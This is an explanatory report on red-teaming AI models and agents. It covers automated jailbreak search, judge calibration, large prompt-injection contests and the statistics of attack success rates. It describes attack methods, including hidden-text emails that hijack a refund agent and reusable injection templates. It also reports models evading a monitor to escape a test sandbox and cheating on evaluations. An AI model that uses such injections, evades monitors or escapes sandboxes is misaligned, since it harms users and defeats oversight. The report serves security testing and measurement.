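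Search methods treat an attack as an optimisation problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, tested several. One makes thousands of slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the answer most likely to be harmful. Another swaps pieces of text one at a time to make a compliant answer more likely, which is easiest with access to the model's internals. A third uses *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward, with a judge's score as the reward. These methods find strange inputs that no person would think of. But they optimise whatever the testers measure, so they may find text that fools the judge without getting anything harmful from the target.

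The retailer's agent runs on a commercial model whose internals the testing firm can't see. The firm therefore spends an afternoon running an attack library, then uses two human testers and an attacker model for most of the three weeks. When a tester finds a promising idea, the attacker model tries hundreds of variations on it.

### Judging what happened

A program can judge most of the retailer's outcomes. It checks the payment ledger for refunds that no customer was owed, and it searches outgoing emails for a distinctive phone number that the testers gave to an invented customer. Gray Swan uses the same kind of check, a "state-based" judge, in some of its tests. Broken promises are harder to judge because the agent can word a commitment in many ways, so the firm needs a person or a language model to read the transcript.

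Testers have to decide what counts as success before they build an automated judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between doing what the attacker asked and producing output that could cause harm. A model that confidently gives a recipe for a bomb that wouldn't explode has done the first, but perhaps not the second. Many researchers never make this choice explicitly. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

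Wan and colleagues then gave the same model outputs to eight judges, ranging from a program that searches for refusal phrases to GPT-4o with written criteria. One of the researchers had also labelled 1,040 of the outputs by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. The team measured each judge's agreement with her labels using *Cohen's kappa*, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4o reached 0.81 when asked for a yes-or-no verdict under explicit criteria. OpenAI's moderation filter reached 0.21. It missed 35 of the 48 successful attacks and flagged 45 responses that she had labelled as failed attacks, including many refusals of requests about weapons.

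Overall agreement rates understate this problem. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of them obvious failures, but they disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. A judge that always answered "failed" would have matched the human labels 95% of the time. Raw agreement is therefore close to useless when most attacks fail, and a vendor that advertises it should also report a measure like kappa.

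The measured success rate also depends on how responses are scored. When one judge rated responses from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% by counting scores of 3 or more, and 1.3% by counting only 5s. Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

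Calibrating a judge means comparing it with people and revising it until the remaining disagreements are tolerable. The firm writes a rubric for broken promises and has two employees label 200 transcripts without seeing each other's answers. Where they disagree, the rubric is usually vague, so they rewrite it. They then compare the automated judge's labels with the ones they agreed on, revise its instructions, and test it again on transcripts they didn't use for the revision. The sample needs to include transcripts that the judge labeled as failures, so the firm can see how many successes it misses.

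Reflection ran a similar check on the judge that decides whether Beam refused a request. It collected three human labels for each of 600 prompts and responses. Agreement between the labellers, measured by *Krippendorff's alpha* (a scale much like kappa), was only 0.6 when they used every category of response, but rose to 0.8 when Reflection merged outright refusals with answers that steer the user towards something safer. The automated judge also scored 0.8 against the majority human label. This is reassuring for this task, and it suggests that a judge can't be much more reliable than people are at telling the categories apart.

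A calibrated judge can still fail when the testers change the attack or the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human-checked labels and found that well-known safety judges often performed close to random guessing after such changes. Testers should therefore calibrate the judge on output from the attacks they are using. Later corrections for the judge's errors can be no more reliable than the labels used in that calibration.

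People aren't a perfect standard either. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) trusted human judgement more than automated judgement, but the field has no agreed rules for choosing or training annotators. Wan and colleagues describe, for example, an annotator who can tell whether code would run but not whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

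### From transcripts to severity ratings

By the end of the second week the firm has about 9,000 transcripts. Vendors often sell the next step as *risk detection*. Software reads the transcripts, picks out the successful attacks, sorts them into categories and gives each a severity score. Every score depends on the judge and on somebody's view of which harms are worst, even though the output looks objective and a customer may see only a dashboard.

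The testers repeat each finding before rating it, because language models can answer the same input differently each time. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report how often a finding reproduces instead of a single pass or fail. The firm's best attack is an email with hidden text that gets the agent to refund an order the attacker never returned. It works in seven of 50 fresh runs, or 14%. If each email had an independent 14% chance of working, an attacker who sent 20 would have about a 95% chance of at least one refund. This is why Reflection AI reports Shade's success rate both by attempt and by scenario.

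Severity combines the damage with the likelihood that someone would cause it. For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange suggests considering how much the agent can do unsupervised, whether the attack persists into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo the result. It also advises against dismissing a rare outcome if the impact would be high. The hidden-text refund gets a high rating because the attacker can repeat it and the money is hard to recover, while an attack that reveals a customer's first name gets a low one. If the retailer's monitoring had caught the refund within an hour, before any money left, the firm could reasonably have lowered the rating.

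The firm then labels each finding using public frameworks so that the retailer's security staff can compare it with findings from other vendors. Three frameworks are common, and they serve different purposes.

- The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications lists kinds of weakness. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. Its first three entries are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means that an agent has more power or freedom than its job requires. The refund attack belongs under prompt injection, and arguably under excessive agency too.
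- MITRE ATLAS lists what attackers do. MITRE, an American non-profit, sorts techniques against AI systems by the attacker's goal at each stage. It now updates ATLAS monthly, and one recent phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.
- The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST first published in 2023, is about how an organisation handles risk and contains no list of attacks. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. The firm's test is evidence for "measure", and the retailer's decision about the flaw falls under "manage".

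Labels go out of date, so a report should say which version of the catalogue it used. Anthropic did this when it studied accounts that its safeguards and investigators had identified. It summarised each account's activity, matched the actions to version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK, a companion catalogue that covers cyberattacks in general, and gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK has been on version 20 since October 2026, with new techniques that involve AI, so the same activity might well get different labels today.

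A label also doesn't indicate severity, since the stolen refund and the rude poem could both count as prompt injection. If a report ticks all ten OWASP categories, the testers may have tried only one attack in each. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to list as a finding anything they didn't test, which seems to me the easiest improvement most reports could make.

### Testing for severe misuse

Testers can check a ledger to see whether the retailer's agent paid out, but they need a specialist to judge whether a frontier model's advice on a biological weapon would really help. Specialists also think of attacks that others would miss. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of chemists, who know alternative notations for the same compound and can test whether a safeguard recognises them.

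Gray Swan's biology tests of Beam show how testers turn expertise into a score. Each scenario covers one agent or method and one step where an attacker might be stuck. A judge scores every answer out of 18 on five or six criteria, and an answer needs 13 points to count as a success. This is a much stricter test than checking whether the model refused. Testers succeeded in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, even with up to 200 attempts at each.

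But a rubric measures how complete an answer is, and a complete answer may add little if the same material is in a library. Testers therefore need a baseline for what the attacker could do without the model. They can estimate this by giving two similar groups of people the same task, one with the model and one with only the internet. In an invented example where 30% succeed with the model, it has barely helped if 28% succeed without it, but has helped a great deal if only 5% do. Application testers can mostly skip this comparison, because attacks such as theft through the retailer's agent are possible only if the agent exists.

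The specialist firm Irregular made this kind of comparison when it assessed Beam's hacking skills. Beam's average success rate on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60% across categories, but it completed none of the long end-to-end scenarios. Irregular concluded that the model could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks and did not materially change the cyber threat. That conclusion depends on what attackers already have, so it could become outdated even if Beam doesn't change.

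The threat model also depends on how widely available the model is. For a model that few people can use, the Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on sophisticated attackers, while for a widely available one testers must also consider what unskilled people could achieve through persistence. An attacker can retrain a downloaded copy of an open-weight model like Beam to refuse less, so its refusal rate is a poor guide to what a determined misuser would get from it, and tests of its underlying capability matter more.

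### The report and the retest

The report should include enough detail for the retailer's engineers to reproduce each flaw and for another team to repeat the whole test. It needs to cover the exact version and configuration tested, the threat model, the scenarios and attacks, the time and number of attempts, the results of repeated runs, and what nobody tested. It also needs to identify the judge and include its instructions, its cutoff, and how well it agreed with people. Readers who weren't party to the contract also need to know who paid for the test.

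Reflection's report is more detailed than most. The paper Gray Swan wrote with the UK's AISI about the 2025 contest is a useful comparison, since publishing was part of the contest's purpose.

| What another team needs | Reflection AI on Beam | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Reflection commissioned Gray Swan | The UK's AISI and leading developers sponsored the contest |
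| Version tested | One fixed software version for its own injection tests; several model variants for the human red teaming | 22 named or pre-release models, anonymous to the attackers |
| Effort | Up to 200 attempts per scenario for Shade; 1,500 hours with Handshake and Mercor | One month, open to the public |
| Scenarios | Topics and counts for Shade, without the full tasks | 44 scenarios with defined goals and success criteria |
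| Judge | Agreement with people for the refusal judge, none for Shade's judges | Automated verdicts, with human experts available for appeals |
| Success rate | By attempt and by scenario | By user session and by target behaviour |
| Attacks | A named public template for its own tests; none of Shade's attacks | Shortened examples, with 4,700 attacks selected for a private benchmark |

Someone with Beam's weights could repeat Reflection's own injection tests fairly closely, but not Gray Swan's. Even the number of scenarios is unclear. Reflection gives 50 for biology, but its breakdown by subject adds up to 150 tasks, and the chemistry figures have the same mismatch. The reason may be something as simple as three tasks per scenario, but a reader has to guess. Reflection also used failures from earlier rounds of human red teaming to train Beam, which is good for the model but makes it harder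 to know which version those 1,500 hours were spent on.

Testers have decent reasons to withhold attacks. A published attack helps criminals, and developers can train on it until the test no longer measures anything. As a compromise, the organisers of the 2026 injection competition released their test environment along with attacks that didn't work on closed models. For biology, it might be sensible to publish a summary and let a second qualified team inspect the full record under supervision.

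The retailer gets everything, because it owns the system. Its engineers change the payment service to refuse a refund for any order that the warehouse hasn't marked as returned, and the firm comes back for two days to retest. It reruns the hidden-text email 50 times and gets no refunds. Then it gives the attacker model a fresh budget to find a way round the new rule, and checks that honest customers can still get refunds. On the second day, a tester remembers that customers never send back the broken glassware, so the new rule blocks all refunds for it, including honest claims. The engineers have to start again on that part.

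## What have large red-teaming exercises found?

Frontier developers have repeatedly paid for strangers to attack their agents. The largest exercises are the prize contests on Arena, Gray Swan's online platform. Two of these, both held in 2025, have detailed public results. Attackers broke every model in both contests, but some models were several times harder to break than others.

### The 2025 baseline

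The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK's AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from eight companies, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Gray Swan gave each agent simulated tools and a policy to follow, and released new scenarios every week. In one, the attacker had to get a medical assistant to open another patient's records. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being the first to break a model. Human experts heard appeals against the automated verdicts.

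Attackers succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts, and every model failed on every type of harmful behaviour they tried. Gray Swan's own summary gives success rates against individual models from 1.47% to 6.49% and describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as harder to attack successfully than most.

Contestants could attack the agent directly, by talking to it, or indirectly, by planting instructions in data it would read. Indirect attacks worked far more often, with an average success rate of 27.1% against 5.7% for direct attacks. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. The average across both methods was 12.7%, higher than the rate for any single model in Gray Swan's summary, so attempts must have been counted or weighted differently in the two sets of figures. The comparison between direct and indirect attacks is probably still sound, but 27% is a poor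 estimate of how often an indirect attack works.

Gray Swan then ran its benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten, most failed in nearly all of them. So in spring 2025, someone with a good collection of old attacks could break almost any agent without devising new ones.

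### The indirect prompt injection competition

Gray Swan's next large contest, in late 2025, tested only planted instructions. AISI and several developers sponsored it, with a much smaller prize fund of $40,000. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use business tools, 15 involved agents that write code, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one scenario, contestants had to plant a message that made an email assistant mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

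The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. They could see the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked developers to switch off any extra filters. But they got only one injection per conversation, with no chance to follow up. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* calls the resulting rates an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability, which seems too strong. Real attackers would usually know less about the target, but many contestants were inexperienced, and a skilled attacker's attempts would succeed more often than average.

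Most scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on whether it hid what had happened. The organisers based the pass mark of 7 on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding the four pilot scenarios, which did not count towards the final rates, attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Agents using business tools were the easiest to hijack (4.8% of attempts), followed by those operating a computer (3.1%) and those writing code (2.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was unusually vulnerable when operating a computer, with 16.2% of attempts succeeding.

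These rates would be higher if an attack didn't have to be hidden to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those cases. Opus 4.5 hid it in only about a quarter of cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. For a company whose agent sends money or deletes files by itself, that 2% matters more than the lower rate that counts only hidden attacks, because the damage may be done by the time anyone can spot the attack in the agent's reply.

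Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and one of its models came first. There are still good reasons to believe the ranking. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160), and the paper's contributors include staff of OpenAI, Meta and the British and American government institutes. The exact rates are less certain, because the organisers ran each attack only once on each model, and many attacks failed when they reran them.

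### Attacks that carry over between models

The organisers tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on the other models and on two that had not been in the competition. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had originally broken. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL had a success rate of 0% on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the 2025 challenge, attacks on robust models had likewise worked widely on weaker ones.

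According to the paper, an attack has to exploit something fundamental about how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, while weaker models fall to simpler tricks. This explanation is plausible, but contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. Some of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 may therefore have started as attacks on weaker models, which would make them look more general than they are. The organisers acknowledge this problem. The sample is also small, at 44 attacks.

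Successful attacks can also be near-copies of each other. One contestant wrote 63 of the successful attacks in the set from a single template, which presented the agent's work as a simulation. With only small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports similar repetition in a contest between AI attackers and AI defenders that the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Many of the 1,433 winning attacks used the same few rhetorical patterns across unrelated applications.

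Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large number of successful attacks can come from a few distinct flaws. Prizes for the number of successful attacks probably increase this repetition, because they reward contestants for reusing a good template wherever it works. Zorz also reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

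### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan has repeated the injection competition, and Reflection AI lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October Gray Swan launched a bigger competition, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Contestants attacked agent software that companies deploy, and new scenarios came out each week until 2 November. Reflection's November report mentions that Beam took part but gives no results.

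Developers' system cards also report attack success rates. In a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 succeeded at rates as high as 92%. In the competition, where most attempts were failed experiments, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5%.

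Claude models eventually earned near-perfect scores on the benchmark from the 2025 challenge. Anthropic, Gray Swan and the British and American institutes replaced it with a harder one, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and 2.0% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives rates of 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5, and reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 web browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark.

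OpenAI measures robustness differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of 2.9% to 3.8% for indirect attacks on the three versions of GPT-5.6. It also reports a much lower rate, about 0.05%, for direct attacks on one version by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. These figures don't show whether GPT-5.6 is more or less robust than Opus 5, because the attacks, scenarios and number of attempts differ. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found only a single score on known attacks for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and no injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models.

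The fairest evidence of a trend comes from tests that run the same attacks or procedure on an older and a newer model from the same developer.

| Test | Older model's failure rate | Newer model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,679 attacks from the 2025 competition, one try each | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |
| Gray Swan's newer injection benchmark, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
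| Reflection's fixed injection, share of 949 episodes | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 17.9% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 0.0% |
| Reflection's simulated malicious user, average share of conversations | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 52.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 4.4% |

The comparison between the Gemini models is slightly unfair to the older one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, since 344 of the attacks were chosen because they had already broken it. But even if all 344 had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have failed on about 37% of the remaining attacks, more than twice the newer model's rate.

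Newer models are much better at resisting known attacks. They are probably better at resisting new ones too, but the evidence for this is weaker, because only the malicious user in the last row, a language model, changed its approach in response to the target's answers. Gray Swan also gives developers the competition attacks that worked on their own models, so they can train against attacks much like those in its benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and presents GPT-Red as a way to keep finding weaknesses.

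The best human evidence comes from Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive. He told Kahn that skilled attackers in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, could usually jailbreak even the toughest models within about a day. He said developers have since made their models much more robust. Fredrikson has watched more of these attacks than almost anyone, but his company's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

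### Does robustness follow capability?

More capable models aren't reliably harder to break. In the injection competition, the correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31. More capable models were slightly harder to break, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation, and with 13 models a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Similarly, GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to break in the 2025 challenge.

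Within one developer's range, more capable models tended to be more robust. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on the small Haiku 4.5. The organisers conclude that the model family and its training matter more than raw capability, which fits the rest of the evidence. This implies that developers have to work on robustness directly instead of expecting it to come with more capable models. Letting a model reason for longer before it acts hasn't reliably improved robustness either. It helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. Against Kimi K2, 30% of the transferred attacks succeeded with reasoning switched on and 35% with it off.

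Capability does seem to help attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used AI models to attack other AI models and found that more capable attackers did better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, was better than weaker attackers at rewording an injection so that the target wouldn't treat it as suspicious. Models that were good at exploiting software flaws also tended to be good at prompt injection. If a developer stops working on robustness, its agents could therefore become easier to hijack as attackers get better models.

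### DeepSeek R1 and Chinese open-weight models since

A far smaller exercise produced one of the most widely reported results of early 2025. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Within days, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, by then part of Cisco, had tested it using an automated jailbreaking method and 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They spent less than $50, and R1 gave a harmful answer to all 50 prompts.

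R1 clearly had weak safeguards, but it was less of an outlier than the headlines suggested. In the same comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, failed on 96% of prompts, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 26%. Cisco also had a commercial interest in the results, since it had just announced its AI Defense product. A ranking from one attack method may also not hold for another. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which covers Cisco's May 2026 tests of closed models, found that the models ranked differently on single messages than in longer conversations.

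Tests of Chinese open-weight models have produced mixed results. According to Kahn, these models were often the easiest to jailbreak in the 2024 Arena contest, and attackers broke them within minutes. In the injection competition a year later, attackers broke DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario they tried, but their overall success rate was highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed American model.

By November 2026, newer Chinese models were doing very well against simple injections in Reflection's tests, but less well at refusing harmful requests. Reflection's fixed injection never worked on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Moonshot's Kimi K3. It worked 0.1% of the time on GLM-5.3, 0.6% on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, 3.1% on Beam and 32.5% on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. When a simulated malicious user spent up to 15 turns pushing an agent towards harm, V4.1 Flash complied in 4.4% of conversations, Kimi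 K3 in 7.0%, Beam in 14.5% and GPT-OSS-120B in 47.0%.

In ordinary conversations about biological weapons, however, these four Chinese models refused or redirected only 60% to 66% of harmful requests, compared with 78% for GPT-OSS-120B, 83% for Beam and 24% for the older DeepSeek V4 Flash. About half of the conversations in this test were adversarial.

Reflection competes with all of these developers and used the conversation test while training Beam, so Beam's lead there deserves some scepticism. Reflection's injection results are more convincing, since a company has little reason to invent a test that its rivals win. Together, the tests suggest that "Chinese models are easy to break" was a fair summary in 2024 but is too crude now, because whether it is true depends on the model, its version and the attacker's goal.

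### Who the attackers were

Every model in the two big contests failed against at least some attacks, but some models were much more vulnerable than others. In the injection competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. A company can therefore make its agent much more secure by choosing its model carefully, though no model in either contest would have made it safe.

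It is harder to say how well the contestants represent real attackers. They were volunteers, mostly hoping for prizes, and the 50 most active people in the injection competition accounted for about 88% of the activity. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Another contestant, who worked in application security at the games company Blizzard, broke models 924 times in the 2025 challenge and now also works for Gray Swan.

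Gray Swan gave the contestants advantages that criminals lack: a target, a clear goal, instant feedback and no risk of arrest. But a criminal group or an intelligence agency might spend a month on one difficult attack that no prize would justify, and keep the result secret. Fredrikson says that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Some of the fall in success rates in public contests could therefore come from a shortage of skilled contestants rather than from better models, and the results alone wouldn't show which. Gray Swan is trying to train more skilled attackers through beginners' challenges and certificates, and invites the best to do paid testing.

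## What can a test result prove?

One confirmed successful attack proves that a flaw exists. Failed attacks only put an upper limit on how often attacks of the same kind succeed, and that limit is higher than most people would guess.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, distinguishes red teaming that produces examples of bad behaviour, a type of "existence proof", from red teaming that tries to measure a rate. A single exercise can do both. The hidden-text email tricked the retailer's agent in seven of 50 runs, which proves the flaw exists but only roughly measures how often the attack works. The best estimate is 14%, and anything from about 7% to 26% fits the result reasonably well.

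### How much does a clean test rule out?

Suppose that testers make n attempts and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run would be. By convention, statisticians reject values of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

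p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all but very small tests this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts, if the true rate is at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Even if 300 attempts at an attack all fail, the attack could still work about 1% of the time. If its true success rate were 1% or more, testers would see 300 straight failures at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%.

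Even a 1% success rate can be dangerous, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.5%, that chance is 39% for 100 attempts and 99% for 1,000. Whether anyone can make 1,000 attempts depends on the system. An attacker can send the retailer 1,000 emails for almost nothing, but someone who keeps asking a well-monitored chatbot for help with a nerve agent will probably lose their account before the 1,000th attempt.

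Combining the two formulas shows that if the true rate is at the upper limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding, however large the test was. That is close to the worst case the data allow. Someone who thought every value of p equally likely before the test would put the chance at about 50% afterwards.

By this standard, the retailer's 50 clean runs still leave room for the hidden-text email to work up to 5.8% of the time. At that rate, 20 emails would have a 70% chance of producing at least one refund. The payment service's new rule is better evidence, because an engineer can read it and see why the email fails. This kind of argument can support much stronger claims than sampling can. To show by testing alone that an attack works less than once in a million attempts, the firm would need about three million clean attempts.

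### When attempts aren't independent

These formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true in red teaming. Testers reword their ideas, and if an idea is bad, its rewordings tend to fail too. If 300 attempts consist of ten ideas, each worded 30 ways, they may provide little more evidence about the next new idea than ten attempts would, and the upper limit for ten attempts is 26%.

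Scenarios also differ in difficulty. On the Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt. If all attempts were independent and had that same chance of success, attackers would have broken it in 38% of cases with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios were probably fairly easy and others close to impossible, so extra attempts on the hard ones achieved little. This calculation can also underestimate the success rate, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

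This is why a rate per attempt and a rate per scenario can both be right but differ widely. In a hypothetical test of 40 scenarios with 100 attempts at each, attackers succeed in 20 of the 4,000 attempts, all in the same two scenarios. The success rate is 0.5% by attempt and 5% by scenario. In the two weak scenarios, attacks work 10% of the time, so an attacker who finds one of them has a 65% chance of success within ten tries. Someone who relied on the 0.5% average would expect a 5% chance. In each of the other 38 scenarios, 100 failed attempts are still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Readers could work all of this out from a report that gave the counts for every scenario.

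Testers can also change a rate greatly by choosing which runs to count. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by the UK's AISI, describes a test in which models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, without alerting a monitor. Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, succeeded in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox. That figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of the total. Counting every run, the rate would be about 16%. The 45% is a better measure of how well the model evades a monitor once it tries, while the 16% is a better measure of how often it both tries and succeeds under those test conditions.

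### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Every rate so far assumes that the judge is always right. Real judges make two kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and *specificity* is the share of failed attacks that it correctly labels as failures. The observed success rate combines successes that the judge caught with failures that it mislabelled:

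observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity reports a 5% success rate, the estimated true success rate is (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ 0.87, or about 2.3%. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 230 really succeeded, and the judge flagged 207 of them. It also flagged 3% of the 9,770 failures, or 293, so nearly 60% of the 500 flagged attempts were false alarms. A 3% error rate produces this many false alarms because failures outnumber successes by more than 40 to one.

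The corrected figure depends heavily on the judge's specificity. At 98%, the estimate would be 3.4%; at 96%, it would be 1.2%. A firm that measured specificity on 200 hand-labelled failures would know it only to within two or three percentage points, so the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 5%. Measuring specificity to within one point would take about 1,100 labelled failures. When successes are rare, it is usually cheaper for people to read every attempt the judge flagged, plus a sample of the rest.

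AISI took a similar approach when it used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated on its evaluations. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified. Because the monitor could still miss cases, they presented the results as lower bounds.

A test that finds no successful attacks is also weaker evidence when the judge can miss them. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight judges, OpenAI's moderation filter caught only 13 of the 48 successful attacks. If a judge with that detection rate found no successes in 300 attempts, the upper limit on the true success rate would be nearly 4% instead of 1%.

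### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack would succeed, given a definition of success, a population of attacker goals and a set of conditions. They argue that two rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test validly measures its own probability. As an analogy, they say no competent medical researcher would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

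Jailbreak researchers have done something similar. One team reported that its new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the old one generated a single final response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but the two success rates aren't enough to show that.

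The Microsoft team then tried a simple baseline on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. They sent each of 160 harmful requests 50 times, without any jailbreak but with the randomness of the model's answers turned up. At least one attempt worked for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries per request. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the jailbreak method's success probably came from repeated tries.

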